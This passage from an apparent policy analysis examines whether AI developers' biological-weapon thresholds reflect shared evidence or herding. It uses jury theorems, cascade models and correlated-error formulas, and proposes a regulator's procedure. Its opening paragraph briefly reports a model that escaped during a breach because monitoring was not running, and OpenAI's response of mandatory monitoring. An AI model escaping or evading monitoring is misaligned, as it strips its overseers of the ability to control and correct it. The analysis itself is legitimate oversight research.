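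OpenAI itself responded mainly by changing how it trains and monitors models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated the model. The company has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds safeguards for each stage, from sandboxes (isolated environments) during research to protections against misuse after release. These changes followed OpenAI's own accident and would have made sense even if no competitor had a safety framework.

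OpenAI moved closer to its competitors in one respect. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Google DeepMind already required a safety case for models at its critical levels, and Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a "strong argument" from developers. But OpenAI compared its approach with aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases are much older than any AI framework, so all three companies may have borrowed from those industries.

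### Naver

Naver probably took its first testing schedule from another company's framework. If it habitually imitated other developers, it would have adopted capability thresholds once most of them had. Instead, version 2.0 of its framework, from 2026, moved towards managing services, which may suit a company that earns its money from search, shopping and other services. This change suggests that a developer can copy a rule once without continuing to follow the company that wrote it.

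### Known, novel and non-novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 policy has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI has separated known threats from novel ones since 2023, so Anthropic seems to have moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from these thresholds, ten months after OpenAI narrowed its own category to biology and chemistry. OpenAI later explained that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get, a reason Anthropic could easily have worked out for itself.

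The threshold for non-novel weapons otherwise changed little. Unlike OpenAI's High level, it still requires help with deployment. The threshold for novel weapons has changed twice in just over a year. In March 2025, Anthropic was concerned about help to moderately resourced state programmes. The next table shows the later versions beside OpenAI's Critical level.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, since May 2026 | OpenAI, Critical |
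|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work |
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Replaces the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need | Enables development, or completes the engineering itself |
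| How bad the weapon is | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous official US class |
| Must the help include deployment? | Yes | Yes | No |

The May revision brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI on severity, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic now asks whether a model can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, a test that OpenAI doesn't have. On a literal reading, a model that helps a team of recent PhDs design a dangerous new virus but can't help them spread it would reach OpenAI's Critical level but not Anthropic's threshold.

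The consequences also differ. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. The two companies now divide the danger in a similar way but do not agree on when to act or what to do. Google DeepMind also separated known threats from novel ones in 2024, but had dropped the distinction by late 2025. Anthropic therefore moved towards one competitor and away from another, which is poor evidence that it was following the industry.

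### What a handful of revisions can prove

Some revisions will match by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can make its rules stricter or looser in six areas, which gives 12 possible changes. One developer makes a change, and over the next year two rivals each make one at random. The chance that at least one rival makes the same change is

1 − (11/12)² ≈ 16%

Among ten changes, one or two would therefore appear to spread even if nobody were copying.

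Suppose also that with strong imitation a change would spread half the time. A change that doesn't spread then multiplies the odds of strong imitation by 0.5/0.84, or about 0.6, while one that does spread multiplies them by 0.5/0.16, or about 3. At least three changes clearly didn't spread. Google DeepMind didn't follow OpenAI on persuasion, and neither of them followed Anthropic on cyberattacks. When Google DeepMind began defining non-experts by their resources in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI kept defining theirs by training.

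Someone who initially gave strong imitation a 50% probability would lower it to about 17% after these three failures. Counting the shared retreat from autonomous replication as a success would raise it to 40%, and also counting the competitor clauses would raise it to 67%. Those two successes came from the same three documents, so they shouldn't really count as separate evidence. The failures are also among the most noticeable disagreements, and a search for less obvious similarities might have found more successes. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on which ones a regulator includes.

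The revisions are evidence against the idea that developers automatically follow a leader. They are much weaker evidence about how the thresholds began, because a company could have copied a threshold in 2024 and made its own decisions since. The shared-evidence explanation has also had few proper tests. One was the 2026 laboratory trial, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind changed its lower biological threshold in the two months after it. Anthropic's revision in May concerned expert teams, which the trial didn't study. No leading developer has yet abandoned the non-expert threshold or moved it far, so it isn't known whether the others would follow.

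## How to tell agreement on evidence from herding

Eight developers agree on the non-expert threshold, but the more they relied on one another, the less weight a regulator should give that agreement. If the later developers set aside their own information and followed the earlier ones, which economists call herding, the agreement would be worth little more than one opinion.

### What independent agreement would be worth

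Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that independent agreement can be strong evidence. It applies to a question with two possible answers and to judges who are equally good, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent in their mistakes. A majority of such judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, and it becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows.

Suppose that eleven judges are each right 70% of the time. (An odd number rules out a tie.) The majority is right if at least six judges are, so its chance of being right is the sum, for every *k* from 6 to 11, of

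C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges from eleven. The sum is about 92%.

Unanimous agreement is even stronger evidence. A judge of this kind is 7/3 times as likely to favour a threshold that is right as one that is wrong, so each judge in favour multiplies the odds that the threshold is right by 7/3. Eight judges in favour multiply the odds by about 880, which would raise a regulator's confidence from 50% to 99.9%.

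The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time. Developers could be wrong more often than right without copying anyone, because they all pay for safeguards, which gives them all a reason to prefer a high threshold. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-sponsored researchers could have leaned the same way without consulting one another.

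### How a herd forms

People can also end up agreeing because each sensibly pays attention to what the others did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this happens, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

In the simplest models of herding, applied to AI developers, the developers decide one after another whether to adopt a threshold that is equally likely, at the outset, to be right or wrong. Each developer's experts give it private advice that is correct 70% of the time. It can see what earlier developers chose but not what their experts told them.

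The first developer follows its own experts. The second also follows its own experts if they agree with the first developer's choice. If they disagree, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second developer flips a coin. The table shows what can happen next if the threshold is right.

| First two developers | Chance | What the third developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 59.5% | Adopts, whatever its experts say |
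| Both reject | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 19.5% | Rejects, whatever its experts say |
| One adopts, one rejects | 21% | Follows its own experts, as the first developer did |

If the first two developers adopt the threshold, the third reasonably ignores its own experts. It knows that the first developer's advice was favourable and that the second's probably was. Unfavourable advice from its own experts would only cancel out the first developer's, leaving the balance slightly in favour of adoption. The third developer therefore adopts the threshold whatever its experts advise. The fourth learns nothing new from that choice, so it reasons in the same way. This is called an informational cascade, and in the basic model it never ends.

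If the first two developers disagree, the process starts again with the third. The chance that the herd eventually settles on the right answer is therefore 0.595/(1 − 0.21), or about 75%. For advice that is correct with probability *p*, the general formula is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

The herd is barely more reliable than one developer relying on its own experts, who would be right 70% of the time. It is much less reliable than a majority vote of eleven independent judges, which would be right 92% of the time. The herd also forms quickly, as the chance that eight developers would all decide without starting a cascade is about 0.2%.

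OpenAI was the first of the eight developers to publish a non-expert threshold, and Google DeepMind was the second. If the other six had followed in a pure cascade, their thresholds would have added no information, and a regulator looking at all eight should be about 75% confident in them, not 99.9%.

A respected first developer can make herding worse. Suppose the first developer's experts are right 71% of the time and everyone else's are right 70% of the time. The second developer then always defers to the first, and so does every later one, so the whole industry is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third on would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then use its own information.

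### How well the model fits the frameworks

The developers' situation differs from the model in several ways. They can read some of one another's reasons as well as their choices, and some of them meet at workshops. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published within days of one another, so they probably had little chance to follow one another, though all four could have followed the earlier frameworks.

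A developer could also set a threshold at any level, which should make herding less damaging than it would be with a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that people who choose from a continuous range generally converge on the right answer. A developer that mostly trusts its predecessors can still move its threshold a little in the direction its own experts suggest, and the next developer can learn from that adjustment.

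But the published thresholds are worded too vaguely to keep this advantage. If Meta's biologists thought safeguards should start at half the amount of help that OpenAI's biologists did, both companies could still write "significant" or "meaningful", and outsiders wouldn't see the difference. Vague wording turns a continuous choice into something close to the yes-or-no choice in the model.

A cascade should be fragile because it reflects the information of only a few people. Even after thousands have joined the herd, one public signal slightly weaker than a single person's private information can be enough to make people use their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two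 years later because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

The non-expert threshold has lasted, but that is weak evidence on whether developers herded. No trial has yet tested whether it is in the right place, and reputation and law may keep developers from changing a threshold even after the reasons for adopting it have weakened.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the research since 1992 in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and conclude that watching others can block learning but can also pool information efficiently. A regulator therefore can't tell from the order of publication alone how much information the later developers contributed.

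### Counting correlated opinions

Between full independence and pure herding, a simple formula gives the effective number of independent opinions. If *n* people each make an estimate, their errors are equally large, and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ, then the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. The table shows this number for the eight developers with a non-expert threshold, for all twelve with frameworks, and for an unlimited number of developers.

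| Average correlation (ρ) | 8 developers | 12 developers | Unlimited developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between developers removes most of the benefit of having more of them. At a correlation of 0.5, going from eight developers to twelve adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion, and no number of developers can provide more than two. Whether the correlation is 0.2 or 0.5 therefore matters much more than whether a regulator counts eight thresholds or twelve.

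Nobody has measured this correlation for the frameworks, and it can't be inferred from their similarity. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually right. The formula needs the correlation between errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answer. It also assumes numerical estimates, whereas the thresholds are descriptions that differ on details such as whether a novice must be able to deploy the weapon. The figures in the table therefore show only roughly how quickly dependence reduces the value of agreement.

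Forecasts of the 2026 laboratory trial are one hint that the correlation may be well above zero. The specialists and superforecasters who made them greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Independent errors tend to cancel out in a large group, so an error this big suggests that many forecasters were wrong in the same direction. Developers get much of their advice from the same community of biosecurity specialists. But one surprising result isn't enough to estimate ρ, and so few novices succeeded that chance may have played some part.

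### Whether a follower adds anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who relies on somebody else's opinion can add to the evidence for it. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The argument that they add nothing runs as follows:

1. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.
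2. A blind follower agrees with the guru in both cases.
3. A blind follower therefore adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand blind followers.

In symbols, let *H* be the claim that a threshold is well placed, *X* the first developer's decision to adopt it, and *Y* the second developer's. Seeing both decisions multiplies the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

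If the second developer always copies the first, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket is 1 and the odds don't change. If it instead copies 80% of the first developer's thresholds, whether they are good or bad, both probabilities are 0.8, so the bracket is still 1 and the odds still don't change.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that this conclusion is too sweeping. As Barnett sets it out, her argument has four steps:

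1. Some followers think before they follow. They check the answer, or at least check that the source is reliable.
2. The agreement of such a follower adds evidence, even though the follower's opinion depends on somebody else's.
3. A follower who doesn't think adds nothing, but this is because the follower is being irrational, not because the opinion is dependent.
4. Dependence alone therefore doesn't make an opinion worthless.

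Barnett accepts that checking adds evidence but denies that irrationality explains every case in which agreement adds none. Millions of people might judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and never misapplying it. One other person might use a different method, based on head movements, that is also right 90% of the time. If the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, the chicken is equally likely to be either. The millions are all rational and none has copied anyone, but they count as one opinion because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree.

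AI testing is uncomfortably similar to this example. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Virology Capabilities Test. If several developers also accept the same threat model, in which a novice's main obstacle is lack of knowledge, they could each arrive at the non-expert threshold independently and still make the same mistake, which a regulator looking only for copying would miss.

Barnett proposes asking how predictable the second opinion was once the first was known. If it was certain, it adds no information. If the second person might have spotted a mistake and disagreed, their agreement is informative. A copier who rolls a die and sometimes writes the opposite answer is also unpredictable, but adds no information because the disagreement depends only on chance.

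Like Lackey, Goldman allows that a second opinion can add evidence if the second person hears the first person's reasons, looks for objections and finds that the objections fail. The two disagree mainly about whether to call such an opinion dependent. Under either view, a regulator would want to know what a developer did before adopting someone else's threshold.

### What an internal review is worth

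To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer borrows a threshold that has a 70% chance of being right and asks its own experts to review it. The experts would approve 95% of sound thresholds and 60% of unsound ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that the threshold is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance from 70% to 79%. If a second developer that is right 70% of the time had independently reached the same threshold, the chance would have risen to 84%. The review therefore adds evidence, but less than an independent judgement would.

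If the reviewers would approve 95% of unsound thresholds as well as 95% of sound ones, the chance that the threshold is sound stays at 70%, however many biologists signed the report. Their approval is evidence of soundness only if they would have been more likely to reject an unsound threshold.

Several reviews can add up to strong evidence only if the reviewers would miss different mistakes. If seven developers each reviewed the first developer's threshold in this way, and their reviewers' mistakes were independent, their approval would raise the chance that the threshold is right from 70% to 98%, but only to about 79% if all seven teams had the same blind spots.

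Changes to a borrowed text are a sign that the developer reviewed it, as with Microsoft's changes to the scale it probably took from OpenAI. Naver's sixfold rise in "performance" suggests the opposite, because a careful reviewer would probably have questioned it.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

Agreement can be credible for reasons other than independence. Dellsén argues that experts' consensus is more reliable for everyone else when the experts think for themselves. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, agrees with the conclusion but finds a flaw in Dellsén's proof. The proof compares a more independent group with a less independent one and assumes that both are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Less independent groups agree more often overall, so this assumption means that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If the two groups were instead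 equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result would reverse.

A developer that hears about a rival's trial and corrects its own mistake becomes less independent but more reliable. Wright concludes that independence is valuable mainly because it exposes a claim to more kinds of criticism. Eight teams of virologists could miss a problem that a laboratory technician or someone who studies terrorist groups would notice. A regulator should therefore ask which professions examined a threshold, as well as how many companies did.

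Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* proposes three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus. The people who agree must use the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence must support the same conclusion, and the group must be socially diverse. The non-expert threshold does poorly on the first condition, because "significant" help has no agreed meaning. The evidence is mixed, since models greatly helped novices with problems at a computer but did not measurably help them in the laboratory. The developers come from several countries, which adds diversity, but many share advisers.

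Miller also describes a 1956 consensus report on atomic radiation that leading geneticists drafted for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed seriously about what dose was safe but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. The biological thresholds could conceal a similar disagreement, because developers agree on whom to worry about but leave open how much help is too much. Nobody has shown that the developers are hiding anything, but the thresholds' wording would look the same if they were.

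Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that when experts disagree on one issue, outsiders have a reason to trust them where they agree, because the disagreement suggests that they don't simply go along with one another. Developers disagree openly about cyberattacks and automated AI research, so their agreement on biology should be trusted somewhat more than if they agreed about everything. The effect may be small, however, because companies that trust their own judgement on cyberattacks could still defer to others on biology.

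### A procedure for a regulator

A regulator can find out more than developers publish. It can start by grouping the thresholds by their likely source. It should do this separately for each part of a threshold, since a company may borrow a testing schedule but write its own description of a novice. Thresholds based on the same test or threat model belong in the same group, even if their wording shows no sign of copying.

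The regulator should then give each source equal weight, however many developers use it. Suppose that eight thresholds come from four independent sources, and that five developers share one of them. The average correlation between thresholds is about 0.36, so a plain average of all eight is worth only 2.3 independent opinions, because the shared source gets five-eighths of the weight. An average that counts each source once is worth four.

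Next, the regulator should ask each developer separately for its reasons, the alternatives it rejected and its dated drafts. A company that thought hard about the non-expert threshold should be able to explain why it didn't choose a threshold for experts, or how it decided whether to require help with deployment. The drafts can help show whether the company had these reasons when it chose the threshold or invented them afterwards.

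Officials can learn something from the answers without being virologists. Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't judge two experts' evidence can still notice whether one answers the other's objections while the other has no reply. A regulator could ask OpenAI why help with making a weapon is enough to reach its threshold, ask Amazon why its threshold also requires deployment, and then show each company the other's answer. This method favours companies with articulate staff, so it should supplement the other steps.

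The regulator should also collect fresh judgements from outside experts before they talk to one another. Anterola and colleagues recommend one such method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), to replace their own provisional figures on cyberattacks. Experts make private estimates, see one another's answers and discuss their reasons, then make new private estimates, which the organisers combine. The private first round stops the first speaker from starting a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden until enough people have chosen.

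Penn State's *Expert Judgments* lists other good practices. Organisers should choose experts from different fields by explicit criteria, break complicated judgements into simpler ones and keep technical questions apart from questions of value. For the biological threshold, the technical questions might be:

- How many people with basic scientific training will attempt a biological attack in a given year?
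- How likely is one of them to succeed with ordinary sources alone?
- How much would that chance rise with a model that doubles novices' success on a standard, harmless laboratory task?
- How many people would a successful attack be likely to harm?

Experts can answer these questions without saying how much extra risk is acceptable, which is a decision for governments. The organisers shouldn't show them the developers' thresholds first, or the new estimates may drift towards the old ones. When a new trial comes out, experts should revise their estimates after reading the results and before seeing one another's revisions. That would separate the effect of the evidence from the experts' influence on one another, which the forecasting exercise for the 2026 trial could not do.

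The same exercise could provide the first rough measurement of ρ. If biologists at each developer privately predicted the results of several forthcoming trials, the regulator could compare their errors once the results were known. The correlation might differ for judgements about thresholds, but an estimate from related questions would be better than a guess.

Finally, the regulator should ask each developer, before the results of a major trial come out, which results would lead it to raise, lower or rewrite its threshold. The regulator can then check whether the developer follows through. Companies that rely on evidence should be able to name such a result, though they may reasonably name different ones. A company that says it would wait to see what its competitors do is herding.

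### What a copied threshold is still good for

Copying a threshold can be good policy even though the resulting agreement is poor evidence that the threshold is right. Suppose again that each developer working alone has a 30% chance of setting its threshold too high. If eight developers choose independently, the chance that at least one of them sets it too high is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. If they all use one developer's threshold, the chance is 30%. Someone planning an attack needs only one model with weak safeguards, so copying could make the world safer, even though a regulator would learn much less about where the threshold should be than from eight independent choices.

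If a common threshold is wrong, every developer makes the same mistake, and no stricter company remains to limit the damage or show that another approach works. The calculation also assumes that every developer follows the threshold, including those, such as DeepSeek, that have no published framework.

A common minimum keeps much of the benefit and reduces the drawback. Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a shared minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which leaves any company free to be stricter. A company could then no longer justify a quick release by claiming that its vague threshold was equivalent to a competitor's. Enforcing the minimum would need new powers, because California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

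Turning a copied threshold into law would also make its mistakes harder to correct. A cascade can collapse after a little new evidence, but Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that conformity based on penalties tends to become more rigid as more people conform. A regulator that adopts the non-expert threshold as a floor should therefore set a date for reviewing it and fund studies in the meantime. Even occasional public evidence can help a lot. In one of their examples, with private information that is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person ends up in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, and 98% of the time if it appears about once every hundred decisions.
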